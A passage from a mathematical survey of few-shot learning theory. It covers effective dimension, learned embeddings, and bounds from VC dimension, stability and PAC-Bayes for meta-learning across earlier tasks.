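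| 15 | 18% | 6% | 39% | 28% |
| 60 | 29% | 12% | 29% | 12% |
| 240 | 39% | 24% | 14% | 1% |

Real classes aren't round, but the formula extends to any covariance matrix. The noise along the line between the centres replaces σ² in the term with Δ², and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c^2)$ replaces dσ⁴ in the other. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the principal directions of the class, then

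$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals d when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the size of each variance, so directions with almost no variance contribute little.

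Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, built a theory of this kind for neural networks and recordings from macaque visual cortex. They found that classes whose embeddings spread over more dimensions are easier to learn from a few examples. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies the theory to abstract rules and lists three separate ways to lower the error: move the centres apart, raise the participation ratio, or reduce the noise along the line between the centres. All three appear in the formula for M. The benefit of a higher participation ratio assumes that the total spread doesn't grow with it.

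Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2021), in *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming Gaussian classes. They considered adding a new class to an existing system whose embeddings lie in a ball of radius 1. The rule gives the new label to any embedding that extends at least θ in the direction of the new examples' average, where θ is the smallest extent among those examples. The chance that the rule captures a picture from the old classes is at most

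$$\frac{C}{2}\left(r\sqrt{1-\theta^2}\right)^d$$

where C and r limit how concentrated the old embeddings may be. If the old embeddings fill the ball evenly, C = r = 1. With θ = ½, the chance is then at most 12% in 10 dimensions and 0.009% in 60. Because the ball has a fixed radius, this is the case of constant total spread: the variance per direction of an evenly filled ball is 1/(d + 2). The argument fails if the embeddings crowd near a low-dimensional surface, since r then becomes too large.

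That result concerns remembering the given examples without disturbing the old classes. To classify new members of the class, the prototype also has to be close to the class centre. Tyukin and colleagues show that, in high dimensions, the deviations of the k examples from the centre are nearly orthogonal with high probability, so their average is about $1/\sqrt k$ times as long as a single deviation. *Towards a mathematical understanding of learning from few examples*, a 2022 follow-up, finds that mapping data into more dimensions helps when the classes become nearly orthogonal and each stays compact.

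Networks seem to gain from dimension in practice. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) compares the accuracy of few-shot linear classifiers across the layers of deep networks and across areas of the human brain. Accuracy varied with the effective number of dimensions in most network layers, but with the distance between class centres in the brain scans. A large number of coordinates isn't enough, since few-shot accuracy on unfamiliar objects is very high with a trained network's embeddings but poor with raw pixels or a network with random weights, according to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024).

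High dimension also helps because one embedding has to serve many future tasks. A single pair of classes needs only one direction, but different tasks need different ones. Luthra and colleagues prove this for two independent, balanced ways of labelling the same pictures, such as by colour and by shape. If the two classes are equally far apart under both labellings, and each labelling has a directional variance of 1/32, the lines joining the class means are at least 69 degrees apart. In their experiment on synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the lines for different labellings became almost perpendicular during training.

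### Choosing which directions to keep

Reducing dimension makes sense when it discards directions that carry mostly noise. By the variance formula, adding one more direction with the same noise σ to the 60-dimensional example lowers the one-shot error only if the two centres differ along it by at least 0.35σ. At twenty shots, 0.24σ is enough, and with unlimited shots any difference helps, so more directions are worth keeping as the number of shots grows.

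This could explain, without relying on VC dimension, why Cao and colleagues found that the estimated dimension rose with the number of training shots. They saw the same trend on miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

Their projection keeps the 60 directions in which the centres of the training classes differ most, with a small penalty for within-class variance. For a four-layer network trained on ten-shot episodes and tested on 5-way miniImageNet, the projection raised one-shot accuracy from 40.0% to 49.0%, five-shot accuracy from 66.2% to 68.1% and ten-shot accuracy from 72.5% to 73.2%. The gain shrinks as shots increase, as the formula predicts. For a network trained on one-shot episodes, the projection raised one-shot accuracy only from 48.9% to 49.1%, so it mostly corrected for the mismatch between the number of shots in training and testing.

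Low dimension by itself didn't help. When Cao and colleagues gave the network an extra final layer with 60 outputs, average accuracy over one to ten shots fell from 65.1% to 61.1%. Keeping the 60 directions with the most overall variance gave 66.1%, and keeping those in which class centres differ gave 66.6%. The networks were small (four to seven layers), and the researchers chose 60 based on its performance on miniImageNet.

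A text encoder offers another way to choose directions. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so the embeddings of the class names span a small subspace that depends on the task but not on the support images. In *Project and Mix*, Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026) projected image embeddings onto this subspace. Accuracy rose on Stanford Cars (car models) and UCF101 (human actions) at every number of shots they tried. It fell on a dataset of Lego bricks, whose class names, such as "Brick 1×3", match CLIP's image embeddings poorly.

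This projection also changes the classical bound. Two class names span at most two dimensions, so halfspaces on the projected embeddings have D = 3, even though CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of coordinates. If a classifier makes no errors on forty independent training examples, the exact count by Leboeuf and colleagues then limits its error to about 41%. The projection may make zero training error harder to achieve, as it evidently would for the bricks.

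Goswami and colleagues reduce the noise in a second way, by mixing each image prototype with the embedding of its class name. The image prototype has an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)/k$. The name's embedding doesn't vary with the support set, but it lies at some fixed distance b from the true centre. If the image prototype gets weight λ, the expected squared error of the mixture is

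$$(1-\lambda)^2 b^2 + \lambda^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)}{k}$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = b^2/(b^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)/k)$. The best mixture leans on the name at one shot and on the pictures as k grows.

### Effective rank as a signal to stop labelling

If dimension affects how much each new example helps, a user might measure it to decide when to stop labelling. *The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) proposes doing this with effective rank, a measure related to the participation ratio. Effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along principal direction $i$. Like the participation ratio, it equals the number of directions when their variances are equal. The proposed index is the effective rank of the within-class covariance, estimated from the support set, divided by $k$. Gupta recommends that users stop labelling when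 the index drops below 0.02.

Across 49 tasks and three kinds of embedding, the rank correlation between this index and the accuracy gained by doubling the support set was 0.64. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the index has k in its denominator and the gains from doubling also shrink as k grows. Controlling for the logarithm of k reduced the correlation to 0.32.

Gupta wrongly argues that every invertible linear transformation of the embeddings leaves the index unchanged because it preserves the variances along the principal directions. Rotations preserve these variances, but stretching one coordinate by a factor of ten multiplies its variance by a hundred and can bring the effective rank close to 1.

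The stopping rule is also irrelevant at few-shot sizes. Effective rank is at least 1, so the index is at least 1/k and can't drop below 0.02 until a class has more than fifty examples.

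## Learning the embedding from earlier tasks

The geometric bounds need an embedding in which classes are compact and well separated, and the classical bound needs one that doesn't depend on the support set. The embedding therefore has to be learned from other data. Theorists model those data as earlier tasks, each with its own small training set, and ask how many tasks, and how many examples per task, are needed to learn an embedding that also works on a new task.

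### An environment of tasks

Most of this work builds on the model in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000). An environment is a probability distribution over tasks. We draw t tasks independently from the environment, and then n labelled examples independently from each task. In one of Baxter's examples, handwritten character recognition, telling "A" from all other characters is one task and telling "B" from the rest is another. In an experiment Baxter describes, a distance measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was used unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

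The learner uses the earlier tasks to choose a family of classifiers. If the family consists of halfspaces on top of an embedding φ, choosing the family means choosing φ. Its quality is the error of the best halfspace on each new task, averaged over the environment:

$$\mathrm{err}_{env}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Bigl[\min_h\, \mathrm{err}_{true}(h \circ \phi)\Bigr]$$

Call this the embedding error. The minimum is important, because a user with ten photographs may be far from finding the best halfspace.

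Baxter proved that if t and n are both large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate embedding has an embedding error at most slightly above its average training error on the earlier tasks. For a gap of at most ten percentage points and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires at least about 130,000 tasks with 6,400 examples each, however simple the embeddings are. So it doesn't cover earlier tasks that are themselves few-shot.

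The form of the result has lasted better than its constants. The number of examples needed per task is of order

$$a + \frac{b}{t}$$

where a is the number a task would need if the right embedding were known, and b measures the complexity of the candidate embeddings. The earlier tasks share the cost b between them, but each task pays a in full. Baxter had already reached this form in the 1990s, in *Learning Model Bias*.

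A small embedding error doesn't rule out bad tasks, but Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound their share. If the embedding error is 5%, the best halfspace has an error of 20% or more on at most a quarter of new tasks.

### What a shared embedding saves

Aliakbarpour and colleagues worked out a and b for the case closest to a few-shot episode. In that case, a linear map turns d input numbers into r numbers, where r is much smaller than d, and each task has its own halfspace on those r numbers. The d inputs could be the 384 outputs of a frozen encoder, and the map could be a projection learned from earlier tasks.

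Learning t such tasks together is a single classification problem whose inputs are pairs of a task number and a picture. The joint family contains every combination of one shared map and t halfspaces. Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved that its VC dimension is

$$\begin{cases} t(d+1) & \text{if } t \le r \\ \text{of order } dr + rt & \text{if } t > r \end{cases}$$

When the number of tasks t is at most r, sharing the map does not restrict the family, which is as rich as t unrelated halfspaces in d dimensions. The map can use a separate one of its r outputs for each task, so each task's halfspace can have any vector of d weights on the original inputs.

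With more than r tasks, the weight vectors must all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. Choosing the subspace takes r(d − r) numbers, and each task adds r weights and an offset, so t tasks take r(d − r) + t(r + 1) numbers. The label of a picture is the sign of a degree-two polynomial in these numbers. Hugh Warren's 1968 theorem limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can produce, so the VC dimension is at most a constant times r(d − r) + t(r + 1).

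For d = 384 and r = 10, the free numbers per task fall quickly:

| Earlier tasks t | Free numbers per task |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 385 |
| 100 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 |

The limit is 11, the VC dimension of halfspaces in ten dimensions. The expression has the same form as Baxter's a + b/t, with a of order r and b of order dr.

If the total number of examples over all tasks is below a quarter of the joint VC dimension, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/8 with probability above 7/8. The learner therefore needs a number of examples per task that grows with r to produce a good classifier for each earlier task, but far fewer to produce only a good embedding.

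### Two pictures per task

In the simplest case, r = 1, the embedding is a single score w·x. Every task uses the same score but has its own cutoff, and labels a picture "cat" if the score reaches that cutoff. Assume that some score works perfectly for all tasks.

Showing that a score is wrong takes at least two pictures from the same task, because some cutoff always labels a single picture correctly. If cats should score above the cutoff and dogs below it, but a dog scores at least as high as a cat, no cutoff labels both correctly. We call this a clash.

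If every cutoff on the score mislabels at least a share e of a task's pictures, two random pictures clash with probability at least e². To see this, let ρ be the share of cats in the task. Each cutoff misses a share u of the cats and accepts a share v of the dogs. The area under the curve of v against u is the probability that a random dog scores at least as high as a random cat. Every cutoff satisfies ρu + (1 − ρ)v ≥ e, so the curve lies on or above a straight line that cuts off a triangle with sides e/ρ and e/(1 − ρ), and the area under the curve is at least e²/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Two random pictures are a cat and a dog with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), so they clash with probability at least 2ρ(1 − ρ) · e²/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) = e².

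The learner picks any score that produces no clash on the earlier tasks. We can treat each task's pair of pictures as one example and a clash as one mistake. Whether a cat and a dog clash depends on the sign of $w \cdot (x_{cat} - x_{dog})$, so the rules for detecting clashes behave like halfspaces through the origin and have VC dimension at most d. The classical bound for zero training error then applies, with t tasks in place of n examples. For d = 384 and δ = 0.05, about 710,000 tasks are enough to bring the clash probability below 1%, and so the embedding error below 10%. The learner has seen only two pictures from each task, too few to find a good cutoff for any of them.

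### Why r + 2 pictures suffice and r + 1 don't

When the embedding represents each picture by r numbers and the classifiers are halfspaces, a clash is an unrealisable set, meaning a set of labelled pictures that no halfspace can fit. The size of its smallest unrealisable subset determines how many pictures are needed from each earlier task.

As the calculation of VC dimension showed, a linear classifier can fit any labels on r + 1 points in general position. If each task supplies only r + 1 pictures, every embedding fits every task perfectly, unless it places the pictures in a degenerate arrangement, so the earlier tasks give no reason to prefer one embedding to another.

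Tasks with r + 2 pictures can provide evidence about the embedding, because every unrealisable set contains an unrealisable subset of at most r + 2 points. To prove this, write each embedded picture z as the vector $y\,(z, 1)$ in r + 1 dimensions, with y = +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A halfspace fits all the labels if and only if some vector of weights and offset has a positive product with every one of these vectors. If no such vector exists, the origin lies in their convex hull, so by Carathéodory's theorem it is a weighted average of at most r + 2 of them. No vector can have a positive product with all of those, because a weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so the corresponding pictures are already unrealisable. In the plane, these subsets are the ones from the proof that lines have VC dimension 3, such as a dog inside a triangle of cats, or two cats at opposite corners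 of a quadrilateral and two dogs at the other two.

We still need to show that random pictures from a task will sometimes form such a subset. Suppose r = 2 and the best halfspace on some embedding has an error of just over 10%. By the fast bound, for at least half of all samples of about 440 pictures, any halfspace that fits the sample has an error below 10%. No halfspace has an error that low, so these samples are unrealisable, and each contains an unrealisable subset of four pictures. Drawing four pictures from the task is equivalent to drawing 440 and picking four of them at random. If the 440 are unrealisable, the four picked form an unrealisable subset with probability at least one in $\binom{440}{4}$, or about one in 1.5 billion. Four random pictures from the task are therefore unrealisable with probability at least about one in three billion.

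This is tiny, but it is above zero and doesn't depend on the task, so enough tasks will expose a bad embedding. Aliakbarpour and colleagues concluded that r + 2 examples per task suffice for an embedding error of ε with

$$t = d r^2 \cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{r+2}$$

tasks. The number of tasks is linear in d but exponential in r. For r = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor $(1/\varepsilon)^{r+2}$ alone is $10^{12}$. Real tasks may reveal a bad embedding much more often than the worst case does, but the theorem can't promise it.

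The method also assumes that one embedding solves every task perfectly. If some photographs have wrong labels, even the right embedding produces unrealisable sets. With more examples per task, of order r ln(1/ε)/ε², the learner can drop this assumption and compare training errors instead. The number of tasks needed then falls to order dr²/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

It falls further, to order d, if the learner keeps all the earlier training sets instead of producing an embedding. When a new task arrives, the learner inserts the task's examples at a random position among the t old training sets and learns all t + 1 tasks jointly. The new task comes from the same environment as the others, so its expected error equals the average error over the t + 1 tasks.

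The limit of r + 2 holds when the pictures can come from any distribution, but fewer can be enough under assumptions about the distribution. Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, recount that in linear regression with random inputs, one example per task identifies the shared subspace once the number of tasks is well above r²d. They show that one example per task can also be enough for a wider class of convex problems, but there the number of tasks needed again grows exponentially with r.

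### What the new task still needs

Once the embedding is learned, the new task still needs about r/ε² examples to find a halfspace whose error is within ε of the best. Earlier tasks reduce the VC dimension from d + 1 to r + 1, but they can't reduce it further because the new task has its own halfspace, which must be learned from its own examples.

If the learned embedding is perfect and has r = 10 dimensions, Vapnik's form with D = 11 bounds the gap at 148 percentage points at five shots and 96 at twenty. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten points takes about 4,900 shots per class, compared with about 162,500 for 384 dimensions. Even if the earlier tasks had supplied a single score and left only the cutoff to learn (D = 1), the bound at twenty shots would be 49 points.

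These theorems therefore explain how much data is needed to learn an embedding, but not how a classifier can be accurate after seeing five pictures. Explaining that requires either an assumption about the new task, such as compact classes, or a different guarantee.

### Training errors and query errors

Benchmarks mostly have more than two classes, and their embeddings are deep networks. Guan, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Margin-Based Transfer Bounds for Meta Learning with Deep Feature Embedding*, proved a bound based on VC dimension for this case. The learner gives each picture a score for each of the N classes and requires the correct class to win by a margin ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every embedding satisfies

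$$\text{new-task loss} \le \text{average training loss} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2t}} + \frac{N}{\rho}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt t}\right)\bigl(C_1\sqrt v + C_2\bigr)$$

where v is the VC dimension of the scoring functions. The left-hand side averages over new tasks and over their support sets, and includes the step of building the classifier from n examples. It is therefore closer to what a user experiences than the embedding error is.

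The term with 1/√n doesn't shrink as the number of earlier tasks grows. If the scores lie between −b and b, C₁ is about 347b and C₂ at least 117b. In a 5-way 5-shot episode, N/√n is 1. Even with v = 1 and ρ = 2b, the largest possible difference between two scores, this term is at least 232, while the loss can't exceed 1. It drops below 1 at about 1.3 million support examples.

The term is there because the average on the right uses training losses, which are measured on the same examples that built each classifier. For a 1-shot prototype classifier, the training error is always 0%.

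Few-shot training avoids this in practice, because it updates the network using the loss on each episode's queries. Chen, Wu and colleagues analysed the effect on the bound in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020). Queries are held-out examples, so the average query loss is an unbiased estimate of the classifier's true loss at any number of shots. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the earlier tasks represent the environment.

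If the embedding had not been trained on these tasks, Hoeffding's inequality would be enough to bound its expected query error. Each task gives one query error between 0 and 1, and the tasks are independent, so with probability at least 1 − δ the expected error exceeds the average over t tasks by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2t)}$. With 10,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.2 percentage points.

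Because the embedding does depend on the tasks, Chen and colleagues use stability. A training procedure has stability β if leaving out any one training task changes the loss on any other task by at most β. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{new-task loss} \le \text{average query loss} + 2\beta + (4t\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2t}}$$

With β = 0 and M = 1, this is Hoeffding's bound. Chen and colleagues show that β is at most of order 1/t when training uses one episode at a time and the loss is smooth and doesn't change too abruptly. The whole gap is then of order 1/√t, with no term for the size of the support set.

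Training networks on leave-one-out losses from the support sets instead brings back a term of order 1/n in the bound for prototype classifiers. In experiments with 1,000 training tasks, the generalisation gap under leave-one-out training was large at few shots and fell quickly as shots increased. The gap under support/query training was much smaller at few shots and did not fall in this way.

### What an average over tasks leaves open

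The bound of Chen and colleagues limits the gap between the loss on earlier tasks and the loss on new ones, but the loss still depends on the number of shots. If one-shot classifiers are wrong on half their training queries, the theorem predicts that they will be wrong about half the time on new tasks. Adding earlier tasks makes this prediction more reliable but does not lower the predicted error.

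It also concerns the benchmark average. Snell and colleagues' classifiers were wrong on 31.8% of queries in 5-way 5-shot episodes. From this alone, Markov's inequality allows up to 40% of episodes to have an error of 80%, the error rate of guessing. Their published confidence interval implies that the measured accuracies had a standard deviation of about 8.2 points, which is far too small for that, but the theorem doesn't take the spread into account.

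A user who wants a guarantee for the next episode can count tasks instead of averaging them. Fix the embedding, test it on held-out tasks, and record how many had an error above, say, 40%. Each held-out task is then one toss of a coin, and the binomial-tail bound applies. If none of 300 independent tasks exceeded 40%, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of new tasks will. (Each task needs enough queries to measure its error reliably.)

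The weak point of Chen and colleagues' theorem is its assumption that tasks are independent, because miniImageNet episodes come from only 64 training classes. These classes form about 7.6 million different sets of five, but at most twelve of those sets can be disjoint. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also covers averages over overlapping sets, with an inequality that depends on the number of disjoint ones. Even if the embedding had been trained elsewhere, twelve disjoint sets would allow a gap of 35 points at 95% confidence. The benchmark's 20 test classes contain only four disjoint sets, which allow a gap of 61 points. These are worst-case figures, and the real uncertainty is probably much smaller. But running more episodes on the same classes can't reduce it, because it concerns how the classifier would do on classes from outside the benchmark.

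The theorem also requires a smooth loss, but classification error jumps from 0 to 1 when an image crosses the decision boundary, so the theorem applies to a smooth substitute for the error rate. This substitute must have an upper limit, which the usual training loss does not have.

### How quickly more tasks help

How fast the guarantees improve with the number of earlier tasks depends on the setting. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *On the ERM Principle in Meta-Learning*, settle the question for a finite number of candidate embeddings, one of which solves every task perfectly. The embedding error of any candidate that fits all the earlier data is then at most of order

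$$\frac{1}{t} + \frac{\ln n}{n}$$

Except in trivial cases, no method that has to choose one of the candidates can improve on 1/t, for the same reason as in single-task learning. If a type of task makes up 1/t of the environment, a collection of t tasks contains none of that type about 37% of the time, and the learner may then pick an embedding that fails on it.

With n examples per task, either the error can't fall faster than 1/n, however many tasks there are, or some fixed n is enough for the error to vanish as the number of tasks t grows. Alon and colleagues show that the second case occurs exactly when the smallest unrealisable subsets have bounded size. They sharpen the condition of Aliakbarpour and colleagues by ignoring sets that none of the candidate embeddings could fit, since such sets never occur. For some infinite collections of embeddings, learnability can't be proved or disproved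 from the standard axioms of set theory.

A rate of 1/t is also possible when no embedding is perfect. *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves this rate, up to factors for complexity and confidence, for networks trained with squared error on independent statistical tasks. The proof relies on the same effect as the faster rate at zero training error. When a network is close to the best one, the difference between their losses varies little from task to task, so a modest number of tasks is enough to estimate it accurately. Chen and colleagues' 1/√t bound doesn't use this effect.

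In practice, more pretraining data also makes each example of the new task go further. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, point out that earlier theories leave this unexplained, because their error rates on the new task don't depend on how much earlier data there was. Their method chooses the embedding on which the hardest earlier task needs the simplest predictor. For regression, they prove that the error above the best achievable falls with the number n of new examples roughly as

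$$\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)^{-\beta^* + O\left(1/(\ln m)^{\gamma}\right)}$$

where m is the number of examples from each earlier task, β* is the best possible exponent and γ is between 0 and 1. As m grows, the exponent approaches β*, but very slowly. Even with γ = 1, halving the shortfall means squaring m, for instance from ten thousand examples to a hundred million. The proof also assumes that the collection of candidate embeddings meets two conditions on its size at once. Fukuchi and colleagues say that constructing a concrete collection that does so is an open problem.

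### Priors learned from earlier tasks

Another way to use earlier tasks is to learn the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound from them. If the earlier tasks resemble the new one, the divergence between the prior and the new task's posterior is small.

In the standard set-up, the user starts with a hyper-prior $\mathcal P$, a distribution over priors, and the earlier tasks turn it into a hyper-posterior $\mathcal Q$. Each task i also has its own posterior $Q_i$. With n examples from each of t tasks, the theorem in Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, reads

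$$\text{average gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal Q\|\mathcal P) + \sum_{i=1}^t \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal Q}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P)\bigr] + \ln\frac{4nt}{\delta} + 1}{2nt}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by t shows Baxter's structure once more. The tasks share the cost of choosing the prior, and each pays for its own move away from it. With ten examples per task and an average divergence of 2, the bound approaches 32 points as the number of tasks grows, and with a divergence of 0.5 it approaches 16.

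This is an average over the earlier tasks. For a new episode, the user can fix the learned prior and apply the single-task theorem to the new support set. If the divergence is 0.5 and the posterior makes no training errors, then at δ = 0.05 the true error of a classifier drawn from the posterior is at most 41% with ten examples and 14% with forty.

Unlike the bounds for environments, this guarantee doesn't require the earlier tasks to be independent, or even relevant, because it holds for any prior fixed before the new support set arrives. It also covers the current episode, which makes it the most useful of these results for someone with one support set and no extra images. Its weakness is that the size of the divergence is unknown until the new examples arrive.

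Zakerinia and Lampert's own contribution concerns tasks with different numbers of examples. Bounds that improve at the faster rate when training errors are low previously required equal numbers. The usual proof needs a certain average to stay finite, and they show that with unequal sizes it can be infinite unless the proof treats every task as if it were as small as the smallest. They avoid this by giving each task its own term:

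$$\sum_{i=1}^t n_i\,\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\mathrm{err}_{train}(Q_i), \mathrm{err}_{true}(Q_i)\bigr) \le \mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac1\delta + \sum_{i=1}^t \ln\bigl(2\sqrt{n_i}\bigr)$$

where KL stands for all the divergences together. Small tasks then no longer spoil the guarantee for large ones.

The last sum matters when each task has few examples. With ten examples per task, it adds 1.84 for each task, so its average contribution doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows. For an average divergence of 0.5, no training errors and very many tasks, this faster-rate version limits the average error to 21%, compared with 16% from the older formula. At ten examples per task, it gives a tighter bound only when the average divergence exceeds about 2.

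When tasks differ in size, the average error also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 40% of pictures in a task with five examples and on 4% in a task with 500. The average error is 22% if both tasks count equally, but 4.4% if they are weighted by their number of examples. Zakerinia and Lampert prove bounds for both averages. They suggest the first for a service that aims to satisfy every customer and the second for one that aims to make the fewest mistakes overall. The first is the relevant one for few-shot users, since the second can hide a failure on the tasks with the least data.

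The number of earlier tasks needed to learn a good prior is still mostly an empirical question. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) learns a prior for predicting how systems with 50 variables evolve. Increasing the number of training tasks from five to a hundred cut the error in estimating the systems' dynamics by about 90%. The paper's theory takes the learned prior as given and does not bound how the prior improves with more tasks.
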